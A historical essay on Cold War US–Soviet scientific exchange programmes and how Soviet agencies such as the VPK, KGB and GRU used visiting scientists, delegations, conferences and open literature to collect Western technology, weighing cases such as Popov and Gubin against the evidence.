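# US–Soviet Scientific Exchanges in the Cold War as Channels for Intelligence Gathering

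## The exchange programmes and what each side wanted from them

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union began to exchange scientists, students, engineers, doctors and performers under a formal agreement. The visits continued in one form or another until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Both governments also used them to collect technical intelligence, and officials in Washington argued for decades over how much rivals give away by letting their scientists visit each other. The answer depends partly on how the two sides set up the programmes, because they wanted different things from them and sent different kinds of people.

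### From Geneva to the agreement of 1958

Almost no one travelled between the United States and the Soviet Union before the mid-1950s. Byrnes (1976) reports in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that only 43 American tourists entered the Soviet Union in 1953, the year Stalin died, and that no American studied at a Soviet university between 1936 and 1958. Byrnes was a historian who had done research in the Soviet Union through one of the programmes he describes.

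In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva and discussed wider contacts. Their foreign ministers met there that autumn, and the three Western governments proposed a 17-point plan. According to *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the National Research Council's history of cooperation between the US and Soviet academies, the Soviet side rejected the plan but suggested that parts of it might work as two-way programmes. A few visits took place anyway. The CIA's *Third Semi-Annual Report of IAC Ad Hoc Committee on Exchanges* (1958) counted twelve formal exchanges that the United States had completed with the Soviet bloc by the end of January 1958, three of them with Poland.

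President Eisenhower had grown impatient and wanted something larger. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, drafted a new policy himself, the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State*. In June 1956 the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, adopted it with small changes as NSC 5607. Its theory was that contact would change the Soviet Union from inside, because Soviet citizens who learned how Americans lived would want more freedom of thought, personal security and consumer goods, and their rulers would have to respond. In Eastern Europe the aim was to revive national feeling against Moscow. The White House spoke publicly of better understanding between peoples, in an announcement carried that August by Physics Today's *US-Soviet Exchanges Urged* (1956). The confidential text described the programme as part of a policy "designed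 to weaken International Communism".

Members of the National Security Council expected the exchanges to have drawbacks. Dulles said Moscow wanted to gain useful technical information and to set precedents that it could then press on weaker countries, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 289th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). He accepted that the United States might have to lose out in particular exchanges in order to gain overall. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover cited cases of espionage by Soviet visitors in the previous six months. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks said that letting Soviet visitors inspect radio tubes went against the spirit of the American law that banned exporting them to the Soviet Union.

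The military objected most strongly, more out of concern about allies than about secrets. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the policy a very great gamble. He complained that Moscow would hand-pick its delegations, but he kept returning to the fear that people in allied countries would see Americans receiving Soviet visitors and demand the same. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey answered that the government should either run the risk or drop the policy. Eisenhower approved the policy the next day.

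The Hungarian uprising in autumn 1956 halted the programme, which revived only in the summer of 1957, according to a paper in the CIA's files. By then Washington was proposing to trade radio and television broadcasts. That August, a CBS correspondent who had just had lunch with William Lacy, Dulles's special assistant for East–West contacts, noted in a memo that the Soviet government was willing if the programme also covered economic and scientific matters (Downs, 2017, *1957. U.S. Considers Propaganda Options for the Soviet Union*). Lacy opened talks with the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, on 28 October 1957, and they signed the Lacy–Zarubin Agreement on 27 January 1958. It covered cultural, technical and educational exchanges for two years. The governments renewed it in successive versions, at first every two years.

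### Why science was the price of culture

Soviet negotiators brought a long list of economic, scientific and technical proposals. The agreement named only three of the projects that American intelligence analysts had reviewed: steel, iron ore and plastics. But the Soviet side also secured a clause under which the two countries' academies of sciences would work out their own exchange, and it kept asking for more. In 1958 its embassy requested an exchange of specialists in pipe-rolling mills, beyond the delegations already agreed, in a note that the CIA's *A Partial Listing of Exchange Programs* preserves.

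The two governments wanted such different things that they could trade one for the other. In *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal in the early 1960s, McGrath argued that Washington could not have negotiated the cultural programme without the scientific one. He thought that American visitors in science, industry, farming, health and education brought home enough to offset at least some of what Soviet visitors took. He saw a clear American advantage in films, exhibitions, broadcasting, publications and tourism, which Moscow tolerated to gain access to Western technology.

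The exhibitions suggest why officials thought this was a good deal. The American National Exhibition in Moscow in 1959 drew 2.7 million people, who took seventy percent of the books on display. Eight later American exhibitions, between 1961 and 1967, drew another 4.8 million people, while the eight Soviet exhibitions in the United States in the same years drew 952,000.

Washington also often withheld approval of technology visits until Moscow made concessions on cultural and information activities, as the National Research Council recounts. Both governments insisted on reciprocity, granting a visit or access to a site only in return for one of comparable value. Byrnes thought this a primitive form of barter, with access to a laboratory exchanged for access to a library, and he reports that most of the American scholars involved had wanted free movement instead. They accepted the agreement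 because the Soviet government would not open its universities and archives on any other terms.

In a Louis Harris poll of December 1963, 69 percent of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars. Only 34 percent favoured exchanges of scientists and engineers, and 54 percent opposed them.

### The organisations on each side

The State Department negotiated the agreements and issued the visas. The National Academy of Sciences, a private honorary society that advises the government, handled senior scientists. Graduate students and young faculty travelled at first through the Inter-University Committee, and from 1969 through the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX). The American Council of Learned Societies ran a small exchange of senior scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the Atomic Energy Commission ran one in nuclear physics. A committee of the intelligence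 agencies, best known as COMEX (the Committee on Exchanges), advised the State Department on proposed visits. The FBI watched Soviet visitors after they arrived.

On the Soviet side, the Academy of Sciences controlled the institutes that did nearly all the country's basic research. The Ministry of Higher and Specialised Secondary Education ran the universities and decided where American students went. The State Committee for Cultural Relations with Foreign Countries coordinated the whole programme until the Foreign Ministry took over in December 1967. The State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT) arranged technical exchanges and also collected information for the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK). The VPK turned weapon designers' requests for Western technology into orders for collectors, mainly the KGB (the civilian security service) and the GRU (military intelligence).

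The mismatch between these structures favoured the Soviet side. The Americans who designed the student exchange dealt with the Ministry, and learned too late that it had almost no influence over the Academy's institutes. Soviet students therefore entered the universities where Americans did most of their research, while American students mostly could not enter the institutes where Soviet scientists did theirs. The Ministry sent 295 of the first 300 Americans to Moscow or Leningrad. Byrnes counted 62 institutions in 34 cities where the American side placed Soviet participants between 1958 and 1969.

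### Who travelled, and in what fields

In the first four years, some 7,000 Soviets and Americans took part in more than 615 exchange projects, according to State Department figures cited by McGrath. These included dancers and athletes as well as physicists. The academic and scientific programmes were far smaller. The figures in the table come from Byrnes, except the peak for the interacademy exchange, which comes from the National Research Council.

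| Programme | Length of stay | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students and young faculty | Usually an academic year | About 650 Americans, 1958–75, and a similar number of Soviets |
| Senior scholars | One to several months | About 300 Americans, 1958–75, and a similar number of Soviets |
| Language teachers | A summer | More than 200 Americans, 1963–75, and a similar number of Soviets |
| Interacademy exchange | One month to a year | Up to 167 person-months a year each way, in the mid-1970s |
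| Medical delegations | Two to six weeks | About 135 American and 100 Soviet doctors, 1958–72 |
| Medical research visits | Varied | 56 Americans and 64 Soviets, 1958–72 |

A short visit could include many institutions. In 1963 six American specialists in medical education visited more than 40 in three weeks, from Leningrad to Novosibirsk, according to Washington University's *Comrades in Science*. Still, participation in the exchanges was low for two countries of that size. In most years between 1958 and 1975, Iceland had more students in the United States than the Soviet Union did. Participation also rose and fell with politics, usually about two years later. American travel peaked in 1964 and 1965, and 1967 had the least academic exchange of any year since the programmes began.

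About eighty percent of the Americans who went through the Inter-University Committee and IREX between 1958 and 1975 were specialists in Russian studies, mainly in history, followed by literature and political science. Only ten percent were scientists. On the Soviet side, about eighty percent of the people the Ministry nominated worked in science or technology. In 1969–70 all 29 Soviet participants in the main academic programme were scientists, and in 1971–72 scientists and engineers made up 31 of 34. The Soviet participants were also older, averaging 34 years old to the Americans' 26. In a typical pairing, an established Soviet researcher worked in an American laboratory for a year while an American doctoral student read in a Moscow library and tried to get into the archives.

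Soviet planning explains much of this. The Ministry seems to have asked for names in fields the government had chosen to prioritise, and several participants told Byrnes that officials had nominated them without their knowledge. But American scientists were also reluctant to go. Few of them read Russian, and most believed that the United States led in nearly every field. Most also thought they could learn what mattered from journals, which the historians and linguists could not do.

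The interacademy exchange was the exception, since both sides sent scientists. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, took fifteen months to agree to it. He disliked the idea that scientists should need an organisation's permission to travel. He also saw that his own academy had no laboratories, while the Soviet one managed most of its country's basic research and could assign people to fields where Soviet science was weak. On 9 July 1959, he and Alexander Nesmeyanov, the Soviet Academy's president, signed an agreement for about twenty prominent scientists from each side to lecture and observe over two years. It also provided for one-month study visits and research stays of up to a year. The sending academy paid for the journey, and the host paid for lodging and research materials.

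Each academy attached a list of the fields it wanted to see, and the National Research Council reprints both. A weapons engineer would have found more to use in the Soviet list, which included automatic control, the latest spectroscopic apparatus, gas dynamics, information theory and the theory of metallurgical processes. The Americans asked for cosmic rays, weather prediction, the study of lakes, celestial mechanics and the conditioned reflexes of primates. But they also wanted to study non-linear systems with their mechanical and electrical applications, and both lists included solid-state physics, polymers, radio astronomy, cancer and influenza.

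### What Moscow hoped for and what it feared

The Soviet government mainly wanted technical knowledge, and its agencies assigned some visitors specific information to collect. Byrnes lists gains in areas including polio vaccines, econometrics, electronics and oil drilling. Moscow also valued the prestige it gained from the exchanges and the impression they gave that it was no longer a threat. Officials used trips abroad to reward loyalty and could withhold them from anyone who thought independently. The programmes also trained Soviet observers of the United States. By July 1964, seven former exchange students were back in the country, working for the Soviet embassy, the Soviet mission to the United Nations or Soviet news organisations.

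Soviet leaders feared roughly what NSC 5607 had set out to achieve. Every scientist who spent a year in California could compare life there with life at home. Eisenhower had hoped for this. While Lacy and Zarubin were still negotiating, he suggested to Dulles a larger exchange of students "in the interest of accelerating the awakening of Russia", according to the notes to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Dulles to President Eisenhower*. Byrnes believed that scientists and engineers who had benefited from exchanges were among the most critical of the Soviet system, though his evidence was mostly conversation and impression. He also warned that Russian rulers since Peter the Great had borrowed Western techniques without letting them alter the state.

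American scientists' reasons for taking part only partly matched their government's. In 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the economist Carl Kaysen surveyed more than a hundred American participants. It concluded that the direct scientific gains had been substantial, but the chance to keep up with Soviet science and bring Soviet colleagues into the international community had been worth more.

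### Détente, lapse and renewal

By the early 1970s Moscow badly wanted Western technology and grain, and President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted visible proof of better relations. At summits in Moscow in May 1972 and Washington in June 1973, the two governments signed a set of cooperation agreements that officials nicknamed the bilaterals. The CIA's *Informal History* lists eight, on the environment, medicine, space, science and technology, agriculture, the oceans, transport and atomic energy. Other counts run to eleven or thirteen, depending on which agreements they include. Most ran for five years. An American agency in the relevant field took charge of each one, leaving the State Department to monitor exchanges it had previously directed. The CIA's historian complained that the US government had debated policy for two and a half years before the 1958 agreement, but this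 time began the debate only after signing.

The bilaterals produced many meetings and, at first, little joint work. About 150 people took part in working groups under the science and technology agreement in 1973 alone, but three years after it was signed only one American scientist had begun research in the Soviet Union under it. The older interacademy exchange continued alongside the bilaterals. Its quota was about 90 person-months a year each way in 1962, and by the mid-1970s actual travel was nearly twice that.

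Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of 1979, days before the general exchanges agreement expired, and the Carter administration did not renew it. In February 1980 the National Academy of Sciences suspended joint symposia and new projects until 1985, in protest at the Soviet government's banishment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov to Gorky. It left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and these continued, although budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for them, helped reduce them to about 50 person-months a year. Krasnyak (2020) argues that the exchanges were never interrupted between 1958 and the end of the Soviet Union. Scientists did keep travelling, but for almost six years the two governments had no general agreement, and Washington tightened restrictions on what Soviet visitors could see. The governments signed a new general agreement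 in November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva.

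## How Soviet agencies used visiting scientists to collect

In September 1985, two months before the Geneva summit, the US Department of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a detailed description of how Soviet agencies collected Western technology. It drew on Soviet data that the United States and its allies had obtained. Much of this data apparently came from the Farewell papers, the KGB records that Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Moscow, passed to French intelligence in the early 1980s. Until then, American officials had mostly had to infer the Soviet system from the way visitors behaved. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls and chose its examples to make that case, but its description of the procedure is specific enough to trace a request from its origin to the final report.

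### From a designer's request to a requirement

The process began with the bureaus that designed Soviet weapons. Before a major project was approved, officials compared it with the best Western equivalent, and designers who found a gap could ask for a Western sample or its documentation. Bureaus in twelve industries sent their requests to the VPK, which was made up of the heads of the main defence-manufacturing ministries. The VPK drew up a list of items known as requirements, each of which was in effect a purchase order. A requirement included the ministry that wanted the item, a description, a priority, the most the VPK would pay and the agency that was to get it. Many also included the firm that had the item, and some included a person's name.

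In the mid-1970s, for instance, the Ministry of the Radio Industry asked for technical documents on the IBM 370, a large commercial computer that Soviet engineers were copying for their own Ryad series. The VPK assigned the KGB to get them from IBM. Later in the decade, three ministries jointly asked for the memory of a cruise missile's onboard computer. This request had the highest priority because Soviet designers were working on long-range cruise missiles and had trouble making such computers reliable. In the early 1980s, the electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips. Collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design.

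The VPK issued 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or reapproved requirements a year. It budgeted about half a billion rubles a year for them, which the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Documents could cost as much as equipment. The VPK allotted more than 50,000 rubles, about $140,000, for papers on the American space shuttle's control system, and more than 200,000 rubles for research documents on missile defence.

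The VPK then divided the list among the KGB, the GRU and at least four other agencies, including the GKNT, the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. East European intelligence services took on some of the work, often in return for Soviet economic concessions to their countries. Several agencies could receive the same requirement.

Besides arranging exchanges and collecting information, the GKNT asked Soviet intelligence to get secretly what it could not get openly, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). The GKNT also processed what the other collectors brought in and monitored how well the defence industries used it. An American official planning a joint working group with the GKNT was therefore dealing with an agency that had its own list of things to obtain.

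At the end of the cycle, the ministries evaluated what they had received. The VPK compiled their evaluations into an annual report for the Council of Ministers and the party's Central Committee, with copies to the collectors' headquarters. The report gave totals for documents and samples obtained, requirements met, and rubles saved. In a typical year, the collectors fully or partly met about a third of the requirements. They kept pursuing the rest, and the list of requirements grew by about 15 percent a year.

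### Where visiting scientists fitted in

Most of the VPK's requirements for technology seem to have been for hardware alone, and a physicist on a ten-month fellowship could not easily take home equipment such as a chip tester. Visitors were more useful for collecting techniques and test results, and for learning which American groups were worth watching. They could also acquire know-how, the practical skill that people learn by working alongside others and published papers mostly leave out. Know-how mattered to Moscow because Soviet basic research was strong, as the US Department of Defense acknowledged, but Soviet industry was weak at turning that research into equipment that a factory could produce in quantity.

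The VPK mostly sought applied technology and engineering from universities and had little interest in basic research, for which the GKNT issued separate requests. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the number of American academic centres named in Soviet collection directives rose from about 20 to more than 60. The VPK listed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie-Mellon, Michigan and three other universities as sources on high-temperature alloys and powdered metals. It listed Kansas, Ohio State, Penn State and MIT for the hydraulic controls used in aircraft and in the Soviet version of the space shuttle.

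To learn whether these lists shaped who came, Pentagon analysts compared the number of military requirements aimed at a university with the number of Soviet-bloc visitors there who had related backgrounds. They found a rough correlation, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a large engineering school would attract both requirements and visitors even if no one in Moscow had connected the two. The analysts conceded that they had little data to show that any specific scientist had received an assignment. The link between the VPK's list and a particular visitor therefore has the least documentary support, although it matters most for judging the exchanges.

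There is some evidence that Soviet officials kept pursuing a subject after the United States refused to work on it with them. In a letter published in *Science* in January 1982 and reproduced in the CIA's *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982), Deputy Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci replied to William Carey of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who had objected to the Pentagon's criticism of exchanges. Carlucci wrote that Soviet officials had used the bilateral agreement on science and technology to propose joint work on metal fracture and superplasticity, the ability of some metals to stretch a long way without breaking. An American government scientist blocked the proposal because both subjects had military uses. Officials later found that the Soviet side had obtained the information anyway, under a new topic called corrosion.

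### Officers, tasked scientists and scientists who reported

Soviet visitors who brought information home had quite different relationships with the Soviet state, though American officials often called them all "agents." These differences affected what a host could do about them.

Some visiting scientists were intelligence officers under academic cover. The KGB's technology branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, most with scientific training. Nearly 300 of them served abroad, where they were known as Line X. They usually posed as science attachés or trade officials, but a place on an academic exchange was another favoured cover. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad and used academic cover less. Oleg Kalugin, later a KGB general, was by his own account already working for the service when he arrived at Columbia University in 1958 with the first group of Soviet exchange students.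 He studied journalism. Even outside the sciences, an officer could use a student year to make contacts and learn how the country worked.

Other visitors were real researchers with an assignment from an agency. The Pentagon wrote that Soviet intelligence had co-opted many scientists "to some degree", which could mean anything from a list of questions to regular work for a KGB officer. Their tasks could include looking for American colleagues the KGB might later recruit. Hosts would have found these visitors hard to identify because their degrees and publications were genuine.

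The rest of the visiting scientists had no task beyond their research, but they had to report on the trip when they came home, as any university might ask of a colleague after a sabbatical. A report on a good laboratory could be as useful to a weapons institute as anything obtained by a scientist with a collection task.

East European services used scientists in similar ways. One regularly invited American professors to teach at its country's universities so that it could choose which to approach. A defector from that service told the CIA that it had some success but seldom needed to recruit American scientists because they were so talkative. Carlucci cited a Hungarian physicist who often visited American laboratories and passed on to the Soviet Union what he learned there about magnetic bubble memory, a form of computer storage.

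### Popov and Roman, 1962

In 1962, CIA writer Amos Wylie argued that Americans should treat every Soviet scientist as an agent. He made the argument in *Unfair Exchange*, a confidential article for the agency's in-house journal, two decades before Americans could read the VPK's paperwork. His main example was Yuri Popov, a physicist in his early thirties from the Lebedev Physics Institute in Moscow. Popov came on the interacademy exchange to do research at Harvard, with visits to MIT, Columbia, the California Institute of Technology and the University of California. He worked on lasers, which were then less than two years old and which American magazines were already describing as weapons.

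Wylie quoted two Americans who had met Popov. An electrical engineering professor, whose laboratory Popov visited for a week in February 1962, decided that Popov had come to learn as much as possible about American laser work. Popov told him he was fascinated by an American device that could burn through six razor blades. The professor did not tell Popov that he believed a laser might destroy a missile in flight within five years, a forecast that was wrong by decades. The other American, a physicist at a large research organisation, had dinner with Popov and found him guarded and cynical. Popov told him that Americans could learn nothing about Soviet work, while Soviet visitors could buy the technical information they needed. Popov wanted to buy American ruby crystals and a laser. He also asked for the specifications of a new infrared detector, which the physicist took as an indirect way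 of finding out how it worked. The physicist was embarrassed to find that Popov knew parts of the American literature better than he did.

Popov's behaviour is consistent with an intelligence assignment, but an ambitious laser physicist would also behave this way in the country with the best lasers. Neither witness reported that Popov had sought anything secret. The Lebedev Institute was a leading centre of laser research, and two of its physicists shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with an American for work in the field. Wylie nevertheless wrote that Popov was an agent with orders to collect intelligence, and that he was back in Moscow helping to build a laser weapon. The only evidence Wylie cited for either claim was the visit.

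Oleg Roman came as a student, though he taught powder metallurgy (making parts from compressed metal powder) in Minsk and had 30 or 40 people working under him. He did research at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State and attended professional meetings in New York and Philadelphia. He also took part in a meeting that an American trade federation arranged with two other Soviet specialists. Wylie expected Roman to write a report when he got home and intelligence officers to question him. This is quite likely, but Wylie had no sign that anyone had told Roman what to find out.

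### Wylie's argument

Wylie reasoned that the party would let a scientist leave the Soviet Union only if it expected the visit to serve Soviet aims, one of which was to eliminate the American political system. He concluded that each visitor "must be assumed to be an agent" whom Soviet officials had briefed and would continue to control. His example of this control was the chemist Oleg Pirogov, who left the United States abruptly in October 1961. The official reason was a family emergency, but Wylie had heard that the real reason was Pirogov's open contempt for the political officials at the Soviet mission in New York.

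According to Wylie, most Soviet visitors read English easily and came to study fields in which the United States led, and their hosts could legally tell them anything unclassified. Most American visitors to the Soviet Union could not read Russian, saw only what officials chose to show them, and met colleagues who could be executed for disclosing state secrets. Wylie saw in these differences a strong presumption that the Soviet side gained more from any exchange in a field related to weapons, such as lasers, computers, acoustics, automatic control, or solid-state or nuclear physics. He thought anyone who wanted to continue exchanges in those fields should have to prove otherwise with detailed evidence.

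Wylie also answered two likely objections. The first was that Soviet scientists could learn nearly everything from journals. He replied that a visit made them better at using the journals, and that a man like Popov would always be probing the boundary between open and classified work. The second was that visitors would take home a truer picture of American life. He answered that the party would not send anyone likely to spread that picture, and that poets and athletes could spread it without bringing back technical information. McGrath's defence of the exchanges in the same journal rested mainly on the cultural gains.

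### Line X joins the delegations

The cooperation agreements of the early 1970s gave Soviet intelligence officers a new way to get into American firms and laboratories. The main account is *Duping the Soviets*, an article Gus Weiss wrote after the Cold War. He had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, where he was one of a few officials who suspected a central Soviet plan before there was proof. According to Weiss, Moscow created Directorate T in 1970 to make up for the country's lag in technology. Soviet delegations began visiting under the agreements in 1972, and Line X put its own people on them. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples from the factory floor.

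Another delegation, of leading figures in the Soviet computer and electronics industry, obtained visas to visit a single small company on Long Island that made liquid-crystal watches. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object. Weiss points out that this was legal, because Line X had studied the American rules and used them.

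Delegations suited intelligence officers better than fellowships did because they visited many sites in a short time and no one expected every member to run an experiment. The agricultural figure is therefore plausible, but it is a poor guide to how many of the scholars who spent a year in one laboratory were officers. Weiss gives no source for the figure, which combines known and suspected officers. At the time, the intelligence officials he approached told him they had no evidence of a coordinated Soviet effort. Vetrov's papers later supported his view that there was one. They listed more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and gave more than 100 leads to people the officers had recruited.

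### Gubin at Michigan

The Pentagon's most effective example in its case against academic exchanges was Sergei Gubin, who came through IREX in 1976–77. In his letter to *Science*, Carlucci wrote that Gubin had studied fuel-air explosives at a leading university under a professor who advised the US Navy on them. These weapons spread a cloud of fuel droplets and then detonate it. Gubin had also ordered many documents on the subject from the National Technical Information Service, the government's public outlet for technical reports. According to Carlucci, Gubin then went home to his work developing such weapons. Carlucci credited Moscow with knowing precisely where to send its students.

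In *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (1986) identified the university as Michigan. He wrote that Gubin was in its mechanical engineering department and came from the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute (MEPhI), which trained specialists for military research. But Phillips cited Carlucci's letter, so his paper does not confirm the rest of the story.

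Local newspapers provide some independent evidence. Gubin plainly did not hide his presence. In February 1977 the student newspaper, the Michigan Daily (1977), interviewed him with another Soviet visitor. It described him as a 33-year-old chemical research physicist, and he talked about how Soviet students put off studying until their exams. A year earlier, a front-page story in the Michigan Daily (1976) reported that the university was studying the detonation of fuel clouds under an Air Force contract that began in 1972. The research was unclassified. A retired colonel told the paper that the interest of the laboratory funding the work was almost entirely in weapons. James Nicholls, a professor who helped direct the project, said that it had not been instrumental in developing the bomb and that the Air Force had had this kind of information for years.

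Moscow did not need spies to know where to send Gubin. Specialists could have learned of the research at Michigan from the scientific literature, and for a time it was front-page news in Ann Arbor. It is also not certain that Gubin worked on the Air Force project, which belonged to the aerospace engineering department.

Gubin also brought his own expertise, having co-written a paper on detonation in mixtures of droplets and gas in 1970. In December 1976, during his year in the United States, a Soviet journal received *Detonation rate in mixture of fuel and gaseous oxidizing agent*, by Gubin, Borisov and colleagues (1978). The journal published it openly, and it was translated into English. The physics in both papers is relevant to the weapon and to accidental explosions of fuel vapour.

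Carlucci gave no source for the claim that Gubin built weapons, although he may have had one that he could not publish. MEPhI's later staff page, *Gubin S.A*, describes a physicist of the same name who heads the chemical physics department. He graduated from the institute in 1969 but has worked there only since 1981. If he is the same man, Phillips was probably wrong about where he worked at the time of the visit. Gubin seems to have been a capable specialist in a subject with an obvious military use, who went to a good place to study it and collected all the public literature he could. It is unknown whether the VPK had given him a requirement to fill.

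The other two scholars Carlucci named are weaker cases. The naval engineer Kirill Rozhdestvensky came from the Leningrad Shipbuilding Institute to Michigan in 1979–80. Months after he left, American officials learned that his research paper concerned craft that fly just above the surface on a cushion of air, which the Soviet military had been trying to build for years. The psychologist Talis Bachman came from Tartu in Estonia to Vanderbilt University in 1980–81 to study how people interact with machines, which has uses in designing cockpit displays. He attended conferences and saw demonstrations of Pentagon-funded work. *Curbs Being Urged on Data to Soviet* (Boffey, 1982), in the *New York Times*, quoted a critic who complained that the letter dwelt on half a dozen bad cases.

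Phillips tried to show a wider pattern by counting IREX visitors by home institution. Over about a decade, MEPhI had sent eleven scientists, the Moscow Aviation Institute four, and eight other technical institutes between two and four each, for a total of 36. All of these institutes trained military researchers and did military research. At the early-1970s rate of about 34 Soviet participants a year in the main programme, the 36 would be roughly one in ten. It is reasonable to suppose that some of them had intelligence assignments, but the institutes also did civilian work, so a visitor's affiliation does not show the purpose of the visit.

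### How many visitors had assignments

In 1982 the Corson panel, the National Academy of Sciences inquiry into scientific communication and national security, asked six of its members with the highest security clearances to examine the secret evidence. They met intelligence officials twice. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reported that Soviet and East European intelligence services screened most of their governments' nominees for exchanges, which supports Wylie's view of the exit controls. But the subpanel did not find that everyone who passed the screening had an intelligence task. The published estimates are inexact and refer to different groups of people.

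| Source | Group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wylie | All visiting Soviet scientists | All of them, by assumption |
| Weiss | One agricultural delegation of 100 in the 1970s | About a third known or suspected intelligence officers |
| Deutch and colleagues | Several thousand Soviets a year on any kind of exchange | A small percentage with known intelligence links |
| Deutch and colleagues | Soviets on scientific exchanges | A "significantly higher" number with intelligence tasks, including a substantial number on the IREX programme |
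| US Department of Defense | About 2,000 Soviet-bloc visitors a year, excluding tourists | A portion probably responding to high-priority requirements |

The subpanel also sorted the known abuses by Soviet and East European visitors into four grades, from least to most serious:

1. The visitor's technical work went beyond the agreed field of study.
2. The visitor could not account properly for his or her time, or spent too much of it in libraries collecting material unrelated to that field.
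3. The visitor tried to evade the limits on his or her itinerary, successfully or not.
4. The visitor broke the law, for example by using a secret drop to pass material or by trying to examine a secure container.

Deutch and colleagues found these episodes disturbing but saw no evidence that they had done significant damage. On this scale, the famous cases look surprisingly mild. Popov asked about lasers, the subject he had come to study. Roman attended conferences on his own subject. Gubin's documents concerned the topic he had come to work on, so even the library clause would not have caught him. Rozhdestvensky might reach the first grade if his paper went beyond his agreed programme. The watch-company delegation used a lawful request to get round the limits on its itinerary. Only the visitor with adhesive on his shoes was clearly taking something he had not been offered. The intelligence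 agencies told the subpanel that they also worried about losses when a visitor was likely to keep to the agreed programme.

Wylie's premise combined two separate claims. The first was that the Soviet state could obtain whatever a visitor learned. This is a sensible working assumption, at least for subjects close to weapons, given the VPK's machinery and the power of Soviet officials over travel. It would justify keeping a visitor out of a particular laboratory whatever his motives. The second was that every visitor arrived with a mission and would try to reach classified work. Wylie had no direct evidence for this, and the subpanel's findings count against it. His own example of Pirogov also fits it badly. If Pirogov did despise the officials who supervised him, he had passed a selection process meant to keep such people at home, and Soviet officials could deal with him only by ending his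 visit.

The proportion of visitors with intelligence assignments probably cannot be recovered, because intelligence officials and American hosts both kept poor evidence. Some intelligence officials knew little about research and thought it suspicious when a visitor spent long hours in the library or seemed less than wholly devoted to the stated project. The subpanel observed that most American researchers would be suspects on their own campuses by that standard. Some American hosts, by contrast, ignored security concerns and filed their reports on visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required them.

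## Conferences and published papers as sources

Soviet collectors could get most of the documents they sent home without a visiting scientist's help. The US Department of Defense estimated in 1985 that they acquired roughly 100,000 Western documents a year, about 90 percent of them unclassified. Between 10 and 20 percent of the unclassified documents were still restricted, for example by export rules or a company's claim to trade secrets. That leaves more than 70,000 documents a year that almost anyone could have obtained. If weapons designers could learn so much by reading, it is not obvious what Moscow gained by sending a physicist to Harvard. American officials argued about this from the first years of the exchanges.

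### The open literature

NASA was the most valuable open source in aerospace. From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, Soviet engineers drew on its documents and on studies it paid contractors to write. The papers on the space shuttle covered the airframe, materials, flight computers and engines, and included computer programs for analysing the design. The Pentagon believed that the papers saved Soviet industry years of research and testing on its own, very similar shuttle.

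The National Technical Information Service, where Gubin had placed his orders, held reports on the design and testing of the Sidewinder missile, the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber. Electronic databases made such reports quicker to find. Pentagon officials worried that individually harmless abstracts might reveal something sensitive when read together. They suggested screening the databases, but conceded that this could also hold back American researchers.

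Deutch and colleagues, the Corson panel's intelligence subpanel, estimated that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union sifted and distributed unclassified Western and Japanese material. The full panel more cautiously put the number in the tens of thousands in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

The subpanel doubted that so many people digesting so much literature did much to speed up technology transfer, but it had seen no useful intelligence about what happened to the material once it arrived. According to Pentagon figures from three years later, Soviet military projects used about 20 percent of the documents that the VPK's collectors acquired, compared with about half of the equipment. Of the documents and equipment that Soviet officials rated most significant, about three-quarters had probably been under some form of Western control. The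 open documents therefore seem to have been plentiful but of little value individually. Still, 20 percent of 100,000 is 20,000 useful documents a year, and open documents cost far less to collect than secret ones.

Soviet secrecy probably kept some of what the readers found from being used. In *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND Corporation study for the Corson panel, Alexander (1982) described designers who avoided untried technology and preferred components they already had. Civilian institutes often received military problems in abstract form, with no mention of the weapon. A physicist who came across the right American paper might therefore not have known that a design bureau needed it.

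### Conferences named in advance

In the late 1970s, the VPK identified at least 35 conferences worldwide as likely sources of data for particular military research problems. Their subjects ranged from lasers and microelectronics to marine technology and chemical engineering. The US Department of Defense published seven examples, ordered by the importance Soviet evaluations gave them.

| Conference | Soviet work that benefited | Collector |
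|---|---|---|
| International Radar Conference | Circuit designs for satellite radars and for radars that detect aircraft beyond the horizon | GRU |
| Conference on Integrated Optics | A new class of optical devices for fibre-optic communications | KGB |
| Conference of the Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body | A radar for detecting low-flying targets | KGB |
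| International Conference on Radar | Signal processing to suppress passive jamming and to detect distant aircraft | GRU |
| International Conference on Nontraditional Energy Transformation Systems | The direction of research on nuclear reactors for use in space | KGB |
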